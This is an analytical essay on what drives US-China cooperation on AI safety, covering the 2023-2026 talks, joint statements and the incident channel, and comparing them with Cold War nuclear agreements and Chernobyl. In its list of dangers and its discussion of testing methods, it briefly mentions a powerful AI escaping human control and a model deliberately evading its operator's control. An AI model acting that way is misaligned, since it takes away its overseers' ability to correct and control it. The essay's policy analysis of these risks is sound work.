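# What drives AI safety cooperation between rival states: disasters, geopolitics or mutual understanding

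## The question and the three explanations

AI safety cooperation between rival states means any joint or reciprocal step that governments competing for power take to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. These steps range from talks and shared testing methods to limits on AI development that each side can check. The most important pair of rivals is the United States and China. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping added an incident channel, through which each government is to warn the other of serious AI incidents, at a summit that otherwise produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Yet neither government accepted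 a binding limit on what its companies may build. The dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

So both governments think AI is dangerous enough to need a warning line, but neither will make a binding commitment to restrain it. There are three competing explanations: no AI harm has yet been visible enough to force an agreement, strategic rivalry gives each side too much to lose by agreeing, or the two sides don't understand each other well enough to agree. Someone who accepts the first explanation would draft agreements now so that they are ready right after a disaster. Someone who accepts the second would look for measures that don't weaken either side's position in the race, and someone who accepts the third would put money and officials' time into more talks.

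### Frontier models and dangers that cross borders

An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities from data through a long and expensive computation called training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. This year's frontier model will soon be an ordinary one, even though its abilities won't have changed, so an agreement about "frontier models" has to specify whether it covers the most capable models at any given time or is tied to a fixed level of ability. Frontier models are also general tools. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser to President Joe Biden, points out that the same model can advance scientific research and help to produce lethal effects, whereas a fairly clear line separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons. This is one of five contrasts with arms control in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan,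 2026).

Four dangers come up most often as reasons for governments to work together. Terrorists or criminals could use AI for cyberattacks that disable power grids or other infrastructure. They could also use it to design biological weapons that evade detection or treatment. A powerful system could escape human control and pursue aims its makers never intended. And as the American and Chinese militaries use more AI and leave less time for decisions, an automated system could start or escalate a conflict that neither government wanted. Sullivan lists all four, along with disinformation, lethal drones and an AI-driven market crash.

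These dangers give rivals different reasons to cooperate. A terrorist group with an engineered pathogen threatens both Beijing and Washington. Accidental escalation is a danger that the two militaries pose to each other, and is closest to what Cold War arms control dealt with. The reason to cooperate is less clear for cyberattacks, because a government that fears AI-assisted hacking by criminals may want the same ability for its own intelligence services. A danger that both countries face can also become an argument for racing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, and concluded that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

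### A ladder of cooperation

States can cooperate at different levels, and an explanation that works for one level may fail for another. The levels below are ordered from least to most demanding.

1. Talks. Officials exchange views and promise nothing more. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 for the first session of this kind on AI risk. It produced no significant results, by Sullivan's account, though the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed further work.
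2. Exchange of testing methods. Each side explains how it checks a model for dangerous abilities. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, concedes that in some areas only a fine line separates testing for an ability from learning how to build it.
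3. Joint statements. Leaders declare a principle in common. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That one sentence took more than a year to negotiate.
4. Incident warnings. One government alerts the other when something has gone badly wrong. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 belongs here, although public statements left open who would staff it and what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed.
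5. Reciprocal limits. Each state gives something up on the understanding that the other will do likewise, and neither inspects. In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in this way, without a treaty. An AI equivalent would be a pair of matching national rules against training models above a certain size.
6. Verified limits. Each state accepts a restriction and lets the other check it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and gave each side's inspectors access to the other's missile sites. For AI, the counterpart might be a cap on training that foreign inspectors could confirm at data centres. Verification is harder here, because missiles and warheads have signatures that an inspector can detect and count, and algorithms do not.

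The steps are ordered by how much a state gives up or exposes, not by how much good they do. A prompt warning about a model that has escaped its operators' control could prevent more harm than many joint statements. States can also skip steps. Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement two years before Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange testing practices.

Some steps are hard to place. In November 2026 Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If both armed forces changed their practice as a result, that would be a reciprocal limit. As a principle that one participant described on television, it is closer to a joint statement. In either case, it concerns how armies use AI and does not restrict what companies build. Nothing the two governments have agreed about AI development goes beyond the fourth rung.

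### Three explanations

According to the visible-harm explanation, governments will accept burdensome limits on AI only after it has caused damage, or a near miss, that they and their publics can see and attribute to AI. Limits require money, slow development and reduce secrecy, and political leaders rarely accept such burdens to avert something that has never happened. Attribution is a demanding condition, since a blackout that investigators blame on faulty software or a foreign spy agency may not change AI policy. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), an article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, refers to a growing number of incidents involving frontier systems. A defender of the visible-harm explanation has to hold that these were too small or too ambiguous to count. The explanation clearly predicts that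 a large and undisputed AI disaster would bring about limits that years of diplomacy had not.

According to the strategic-rivalry explanation, leaders may understand the danger and still refuse to accept limits, because limits would weaken their position against each other. They care about relative gains (what the rival gets out of a deal compared with what they get), and they face a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make the other less secure. Trump's stated reasoning fits this explanation. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement is weak evidence on its own, since he might have opposed guardrails for domestic reasons even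 if China had no AI industry. If rivalry is the main obstacle, rival states should agree only to measures that have almost no effect on their competitive positions.

The third explanation is that the two governments don't understand each other's concerns, terms and safeguards well enough to see which agreements would suit them both. Sheehan describes how leaders with no information about the other side's testing will assume that it has abandoned safety to win, and so race harder themselves. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, argue that cooperation between rivals typically begins with sustained dialogue that identifies shared interests, and cite American and Soviet work to prevent unintended nuclear detonations. Some who hold this view put their hopes in epistemic communities, which are networks of experts across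 countries who share beliefs about causes and remedies and have influence on governments. Differences of vocabulary are easy to find. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in September, while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". This mismatch is probably harmless, because everyone involved knows that the two names refer to the same meetings. Supporting this explanation requires cases in which a misunderstanding prevented an agreement.

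Scholars of international relations have argued about a more general version of the question since the 1980s. They use the word "regime" for the shared principles, rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow in some field, such as trade or whaling. *Theories of International Regimes* (1997), by Andreas Hasenclever, Peter Mayer and Volker Rittberger, sorts the theories into three families. In power-based theories, whether a regime forms depends on the distribution of power and each state's concern for its relative standing. In interest-based theories, states care mainly about their own gains, but often fail to reach a deal that would benefit all of them because each fears that the others will cheat. Monitoring and reliable information can solve that problem. Knowledge-based theories first explain how states come to believe that they have a given interest.

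The strategic-rivalry explanation belongs mostly with the power-based theories, but part of it is interest-based. A government that would accept a limit if it could be sure its rival would comply has a verification problem. Better inspection would help with that problem, but it would not sway a government determined to stay ahead. The mutual-understanding explanation is knowledge-based when it concerns beliefs about what AI can do and which risks are real, but closer to the interest-based theories when it concerns missing facts about the other side's conduct.

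The visible-harm explanation doesn't fit neatly into any one of the three families. After a disaster, governments might learn something new about the technology (knowledge) or raise their estimate of what they lose without an agreement (interest). Voters might also become angry enough that inaction is dangerous for the people in office, but domestic politics isn't central to any of the families. Because the visible-harm explanation is about when states act, and the other two are about what stands in their way, visible harm can be a cause of cooperation and still depend on one of those two obstacles being overcome.

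### Triggers, conditions and the binding constraint

Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "drives" or "causes". They may mean a trigger, a necessary condition or a sufficient condition. A trigger starts talks at a particular moment. A necessary condition is one without which a given kind of cooperation does not happen. A sufficient condition brings the cooperation about whatever else is true. No AI disaster preceded the Geneva talks of 2024, so visible harm is not necessary for talks, though it could still be necessary for limits.

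A disaster can bring rival states to the table, but their rivalry can still prevent them from agreeing to limit AI. Suppose that criminals use an AI model to shut down payment systems in Chicago and Shanghai for four days, and that both governments publicly confirm the cause. Within a month their ministers meet. The American side proposes that both countries restrict models with strong hacking abilities. The Chinese side will agree if Washington relaxes its controls on chip exports, but Washington refuses. The Americans then propose inspections of data centres, which Chinese security officials think would let in spies. After five months the ministers publish only a statement against AI-assisted crime and set a date for another meeting.

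The binding constraint on cooperation is the obstacle whose removal, with everything else unchanged, would most increase cooperation. The term comes from economics and is useful here because all three explanations are probably true to some degree. A government will accept a limit when the harm it expects to avoid outweighs what it expects to lose in the contest with its rival, including its losses if the rival cheats. According to the visible-harm explanation, leaders underestimate the harm. According to the rivalry explanation, the expected losses are too large for a limit to be worthwhile. According to the mutual-understanding explanation, each government misjudges how the other weighs the harm against the losses, so they miss deals that both would accept. In the invented case, less rivalry would have changed a great deal, while better understanding would have changed little because each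 delegation already knew quite well what the other wanted and why.

Under this definition, the answer can change over time and from one rung of the ladder to the next, because once one obstacle is removed, another may become the one that prevents cooperation. The size of the change also matters, so the useful comparison is between changes of a size that could plausibly happen. Extreme cases don't help much, because a catastrophe that killed millions might overwhelm any rivalry, and a complete end to rivalry would mostly remove the need for a disaster.

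### Why the United States and China

The two countries lead the world in AI investment, research and deployment, and together account for most progress in AI, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Sheehan describes them as the two countries building the most advanced systems. Limits that covered every country except these two would therefore miss most of the danger. Cooperation between them is also a better test of the three explanations than cooperation among allies, because the strategic-rivalry explanation doesn't apply when allies such as Britain and the United States share testing methods.

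Russia is also a nuclear-armed rival of the United States, but it has contributed little to the evidence on AI. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint peace declaration in Shenzhen in November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) and Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) both list its contents as nuclear risk, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. Trump said that week that guardrails for AI were good, but he was describing a conversation with Xi alone. Russia's influence has been indirect. It had opposed language similar to the 2024 nuclear statement in multilateral bodies, so China had to depart from Moscow's position to agree with Washington. Sullivan gives this as one reason the outcome was in doubt.

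Governments other than the United States and China have mattered mainly as hosts and sponsors. Britain convened the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks. These other governments would matter more if many states could afford to build or run models with dangerous abilities, because a US-China agreement would then cover a smaller share of the risk.

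## What the United States and China did about AI risk from 2023 to 2025

### Bletchley and Woodside

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the British summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration on AI safety. They accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misused them or because the models did not behave as intended, and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), each government would make its own policies to suit its own laws. They all agreed to support scientific research and meet again in 2024, but the declaration did not require anyone to restrict a model.

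China's position at the summit was awkward. Britain did not list it among the "like-minded" participants in the ministers' meeting on the second day, and no Chinese delegate appeared in the group photograph. But China's science ministry later said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had also attended the ministers' meeting (The Japan Times, 2023).

Two weeks later, on 15 November, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, south of San Francisco, and agreed to open government talks on AI (Xinhua, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI*, 2023). The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced systems. The Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI alongside fields such as counter-narcotics, as Huang, Kardon and Sheehan noted in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023). Sheehan also warned that Chinese ministries were pushing different approaches to AI, and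 that Washington needed to know the interests and abilities of the ministry it met. The science ministry had led the delegation to Bletchley, but the internet regulator was writing China's AI rules.

In June 2023 Sullivan had announced that the Biden administration would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision, according to the Deccan Herald. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) before Woodside that Washington and Beijing might well agree on this point, but they did not. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's most senior foreign policy official. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* attributes the failure partly to inexperience, since the two governments had apparently held few direct conversations about military AI. The United States had already promised on its own to keep humans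 in control of nuclear decisions, so it was asking China to match that policy without giving up anything new itself.

### The Geneva talks

The talks agreed at Woodside took six months to arrange. Shortly before they began, American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI and did not expect any particular result, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and any negotiation over American policies for protecting technology, at a time when Washington was tightening its export controls on AI chips.

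The delegations, with roughly nine officials on each side, met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. He came with officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

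At their first AI dialogue, the United States and China each explained how they saw the risks of AI and what they were doing about them. Both wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer, but each also had a complaint. The White House (2024) said the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but gave no examples. According to the Chinese summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and called for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI. Keaten and Chan (2024) observed in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States.

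The most common explanation for why the meeting achieved little is that the wrong people attended. Singer writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give a similar account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) and add that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, from Geopolitechs, reports that some American participants complained privately that the Chinese side did not seriously engage with the dangers of frontier models.

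The official lists of participants make this explanation less convincing. China did send the ministries and the regulator that deal with AI at home, and the two Americans in charge came from the National Security Council and the State Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* faults the staffing on both sides. It says neither government sent an institution with both the technical capacity to assess frontier models and authority over them, because neither had one. The American complaint may still be fair, since the lists don't show how much the individual participants knew.

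The two governments also disagreed about the purpose of the meeting, and would have done so whoever attended. China wanted to discuss chips, which the Americans had ruled out in advance. Singer notes that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, had no chance in 2024. One meeting is too little evidence to tell whether better-matched delegations could have made progress on testing or accident risks without discussing chips.

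No second meeting took place. Sullivan and Wang met in Beijing in late August and agreed to hold another round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). They had still not set a date when Biden left office in January 2025.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The United States and China found it easier to support each other at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both later listed this among their achievements.

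The American resolution put more weight on safeguards, while the Chinese one was mainly about access. The Chinese resolution called for developing countries to be able to pursue AI in a "non-discriminatory" environment, as quoted by Project Syndicate, and that word could be read as a criticism of export controls. Supporting both resolutions required little, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding and these two left out military AI.

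### The sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Each government published its own summary of the meeting. The English texts of both refer to "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which the leaders "affirmed" in the American version and "stressed" in the Chinese one.

The surrounding sentences match less well. In the American summary, the leaders also affirmed the need to address AI risks and improve AI safety, and agreed that military AI called for prudence. The Chinese text includes none of this. In it, the leaders support international cooperation and "AI for good and for all". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces both summaries. The nuclear sentence was therefore the only specific point about AI risk that both governments were willing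 to publish.

Sullivan writes that the negotiation took more than a year partly because agreeing required China to depart from Russia's position, and partly because Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. He adds that reaching agreement with them on major security matters is never easy.

This is the recollection of one negotiator, who has some reason to present a modest sentence as hard-won. It also doesn't explain why China's position changed. China had declined as recently as that September to endorse a document with similar nuclear language at a conference on military AI in Seoul. When a reporter in Lima asked how Beijing had come to agree, Sullivan said that he couldn't speak for its decision-making, and that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one, according to the White House (2024) transcript.

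Sullivan told the reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was more concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on almost anything in either field, and he thought a basic principle was a good place to start. He said he had received no assurances that the incoming Trump administration would honour the statement.

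The sentence is also narrow: it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both armed forces can still use AI in the early-warning and intelligence systems that inform that decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and would like the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Neither side's restraint was conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and that they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

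The dates suggest that the Geneva talks had a weaker connection to this result than AI Safety in China claims. Sullivan had announced the goal almost a year before Geneva, and after Woodside he was pursuing it directly with Wang. The talks may have helped, but the sentence would probably have needed those senior contacts anyway.

### A testing network without China

Days after the Lima meeting, the United States hosted the first gathering of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. These institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models, and Britain founded the first around the time of the Bletchley summit. Members would share research on what models can do and develop common practices for testing them. Geopolitechs reports that the United States did not invite China.

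A year earlier, the Bletchley signatories had promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. The institutes' network included a broad range of countries, among them Kenya and Singapore, but left out China, the only country besides the United States that was building models near the frontier. The United States was exchanging testing methods with its partners in the same month that its president agreed on a nuclear principle with Xi.

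### Separate paths in 2025

Three weeks after Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, France hosted the next summit in the Bletchley series, renamed the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China, signed its closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain objected instead that the statement was too vague on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The Paris text had much less to do with catastrophic risk than the Bletchley one, so the refusals can't be read simply as a rejection of AI safety.

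In July, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China had argued since before Geneva that AI governance should include developing countries, and this would give it an institution of its own through which to promote that view. The organization launched in 2026 with a speech by Xi, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

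Official talks on AI safety did not resume in 2025. The Trump administration showed little interest in reviving them, though some observers had expected it to, and its discussions with China about AI were mostly about chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs. Experts and companies from the two countries kept meeting in unofficial "Track II" dialogues, which can't commit a government to anything.

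The Asia Society blames the change of administration for ending the Geneva channel, which depended on diplomats and White House staff and had no permanent technical body. That explanation is plausible for 2025, but it doesn't account for the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration, when the officials who had set up the talks were still in their jobs and had agreed to meet again.

### Where the events fall on the ladder

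| Date | Event | Rung | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joint statement | Both, with 26 other countries and the EU |
| November 2023 | Woodside decision to open talks | Talks (promised) | Both |
| March and July 2024 | UN resolutions | Joint statement | Both, as co-sponsors |
| May 2024 | Geneva meeting | Talks | Both |
| November 2024 | Nuclear statement | Joint statement | Both |
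| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Exchange of testing methods | United States only |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Joint statement | China only |
| July 2025 | Proposed World AI Cooperation Organization | None yet | China only |

The nuclear statement fits better among the joint statements, though it is the one event that might belong in the higher category of reciprocal limits. The United States had adopted the policy long before Lima, and there is no public sign that China changed its practice afterwards.

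Before the Paris summit, the United States and China readily endorsed broad declarations on AI, joining dozens of other countries in backing three of them in eight months. Bilaterally, they held one day of talks and agreed on one sentence, which took longer than everything else. They did not exchange testing methods through any official channel, set up a line for incident warnings or limit what their companies could build, and none of their agreements gave either side a way to check the other's compliance.

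## The case that visible harm must come first

Perhaps the United States and China had not agreed on any limits on AI by the end of 2025 simply because AI had not yet hurt enough people. Cuthbertson (2025), in *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*, reports that experts fear governments will take the danger seriously only after a catastrophe, when it may be too late. People who work on AI policy use the term "warning shot" for a smaller disaster that comes early enough for governments to act. Some of them hope for one, as the campaigner Holly Elmore (2025) complains in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*.

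### From a disaster to an agreement

For a disaster to lead to an agreement between rivals, six things have to happen, and each can fail.

1. Something goes wrong. An AI system causes damage, or nearly does, suddenly enough that people remember the day. A harm that builds slowly may never have such a day.
2. Investigators trace the harm to AI, and the public believes them. A government may prefer to blame a careless contractor.
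3. Officials and voters pay attention. This usually lasts for weeks or months, and another crisis can cut it short.
4. Somebody has a workable proposal ready. Without one, officials reach for whatever is to hand, which may have little to do with the cause.
5. Leaders decide that limits are worth what they cost. They may decide instead that the benefits of AI justify the danger.
6. The two governments settle on terms. Each may want a limit and still not trust the other to keep it.

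The first five steps come from research on domestic politics. In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams: problems that compete for attention, solutions that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes the national mood and the party in power. When the three join, a "policy window" opens and change becomes possible for a short time. Kingdon thought problems often need a push, such as a focusing event. Thomas Birkland later narrowed that term, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *During Disaster* (2021). For Birkland, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it harms a particular place or group or reveals that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

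The mechanism worked well after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, which broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, because the mechanism fails at the fifth step, when each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after disasters and industrial accidents. Birkland (2019) describes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* how opponents of a new rule can also delay it until the alarm fades and the rule's costs become clear.

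Even lasting attention may not be enough to change policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who gets to decide it. Under such an arrangement, an issue can stay on the agenda for years without any change in policy. In AI, the leading companies and the security agencies are the obvious candidates to hold such a monopoly.

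The theory fits rival states less well than it fits Congress, which Kingdon studied. A treaty needs a window to open in both states at roughly the same time, and one of them is a one-party state. The visible-harm explanation can also become circular. Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract. That uncertainty lets defenders of the explanation say that any disaster which produced no agreement wasn't visible enough. To test the explanation fairly, researchers have to judge visibility by the event itself (the deaths, the damage, the suddenness, the clarity of the cause) before looking at what followed.

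### Alarm without a disaster

A government could also become alarmed about AI before any disaster, and the term "risk awareness moment" allows for this. Oliver Guest's *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023), written at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines it as the point after which concern about extreme AI risk in some audience is high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. Measures are extreme if they are very burdensome or if almost nobody would currently consider them. The relevant audience depends on the measure. A pact between AI companies might need only their leaders to be alarmed, while national regulation would need officials and perhaps the public to be alarmed.

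The term "warning shot" suggests that people were calm until they saw something that worried them. Guest's term describes a state of opinion, whether it resulted from an accident, a book or a speech, and concern could rise overnight or over several years.

Guest gives three reasons why such a moment would not be enough. Good measures may be too hard to put in place quickly. People who learn how dangerous AI could be may also learn how useful it could be, and decide to accept the risk. And two countries that want an agreement may be unable to commit to one because each expects the other to cheat.

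In 2023 Guest also considered a very demanding agreement that would prohibit training runs likely to produce powerful systems with aims their makers did not intend. It would rely on site inspections and monitoring devices in chips, which puts it on the top rung of the ladder. Guest thought it about 90% likely that this agreement would need a risk awareness moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and about 60% likely that it would need one among the general public in at least one of them.

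Guest then supposed that elites and publics in both countries were already alarmed about AI, and that campaigners were pushing hard for the agreement. Under those conditions, Guest gave a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree informally on what to ask for and, if they did, a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would begin. Together these give 42%, which Guest rounded to 40%. "Serious" meant that the talks would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first, so the figure is close to a forecast of success. Guest therefore thought failure more likely than not even with both countries thoroughly alarmed, which is much weaker than the claim that a large AI disaster would bring about limits.

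Guest arrived at these percentages by weighing different considerations, because there was no good record of how often proposed agreements come about. The forecast of how long an agreement would take has a firmer basis. Guest averaged five groups of past agreements, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and got 4.5 years from the start of formal negotiations to signature. In one group, richer countries without nuclear weapons took 9.4 years on average to conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while the averages for the other four groups were between 2.9 and 3.9 years. Without the safeguards agreements, the same weights would give about 3.3 years. Guest then adjusted for how quickly frightened leaders might act and how difficult it is to verify AI, and settled on about four years from the risk awareness moments to a signature, with a 90%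 interval of two to eight years.

Guest also argued that alarm in one country might be enough, because the alarmed government could offer the other a concession on a different subject. A frightened American government might reconsider the "chips for safety" deal that had no chance in 2024, but that would give China's AI industry what it most needs to catch up. A concession on tariffs would avoid that problem. In any case, Guest doubted that alarm would stay in one country for long, and was about 70% confident that Chinese policy elites would become alarmed within a year of American ones.

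### The Cuban missile crisis, the hotline and the test ban

People who argue that visible harm must come first tend to favour nuclear precedents. Geopolitechs cites the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl as events that led to agreements, and suggested in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model might have given governments a similar shock. The crisis and the accident did lead to agreements, but in both cases officials already had much of the text.

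In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they had signed two agreements. The first set up the "hotline", a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, both governments had proposed better communication between their leaders before the crisis, the Americans in April 1962 and the Soviets in July. But the Soviets had offered it only as part of a programme for general disarmament, which was making no progress. In December, two months after the crisis, the Americans suggested taking up such measures separately, and the two sides signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963.

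The hotline required very little of either side. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by FAS, each government maintained its own end of the link and ensured that messages reached its leader promptly. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step". The hotline is good evidence for the visible-harm explanation because a near miss turned one clause of a stalled package into a working agreement in less than eight months.

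The second agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963, is weaker evidence because the two sides were discussing a test ban before the crisis. On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before it began, the United States and Britain presented two drafts to the Soviets in Geneva. One would have banned all nuclear tests, with international inspections to check suspicious tremors. The other covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The American delegate pointed out that this partial ban would need no international verification, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962). Khrushchev discussed a test ban in a letter to Kennedy on 28 September, as the Office of the Historian's *241. Editorial Note* records.

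The Cuban missile crisis did make both leaders keener on a test ban. On 28 October 1962, as the crisis ended, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that they should give priority to a test ban and to curbing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *239. Editorial Note*. In December Khrushchev indicated that he might accept two or three inspections a year, according to the IAEA. The Americans had considered eight to ten sufficient, and on 1 April 1963 they and the British proposed seven, according to an official history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev would not go above three, and the two governments could not agree on a number even though they had just come close to nuclear war.

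So they left out underground tests and signed the version that needed no inspectors. Khrushchev had rejected it until late spring. The National Security Archive (2003) credits secret letters between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy that June with breaking the deadlock, and it shows that Kennedy also wanted a treaty to hinder China's nuclear programme. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, which benefited public health, but underground tests became routine. According to the Nuclear Museum, the US State Department has acknowledged that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons.

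Radioactive fallout, a slower harm, had first put a test ban on the agenda. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died. In 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Public alarm grew over several years and helped bring about a reciprocal limit on testing well before the missile crisis. The Soviets stopped testing in March 1958, and that August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if they and the British would do the same.

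Sudden events then set the test ban back at least twice before one helped it. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had narrowed their differences on a treaty to two questions, which they left for a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the chance of a treaty disappeared, as the National Security Archive recounts. The halt in testing ended in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin.

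### Chernobyl and the 1986 conventions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. Five months after the explosion, on 26 September, IAEA members adopted two conventions, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to warn any country that its accident might contaminate. The Convention on Assistance sets out how states request and offer help in an emergency, but does not oblige anyone to give it.

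Governments were not negotiating either treaty when the reactor exploded. But the drafters could work from non-binding guidelines that the IAEA had published on assistance in 1984 and on the reporting of accidents in 1985. Both superpowers also belonged to the IAEA and accepted its engineers and lawyers. The closest equivalent for AI, the network of safety institutes that first met in 2024, left China out.

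Two other reactor accidents help show why Chernobyl had this effect. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a reactor partly melted down but released very little radiation, and no treaty followed. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan. Severity therefore doesn't predict the response very well. Chernobyl contaminated other countries and showed that no binding international rule had required Moscow to warn its neighbours, a specific gap that a short treaty could close.

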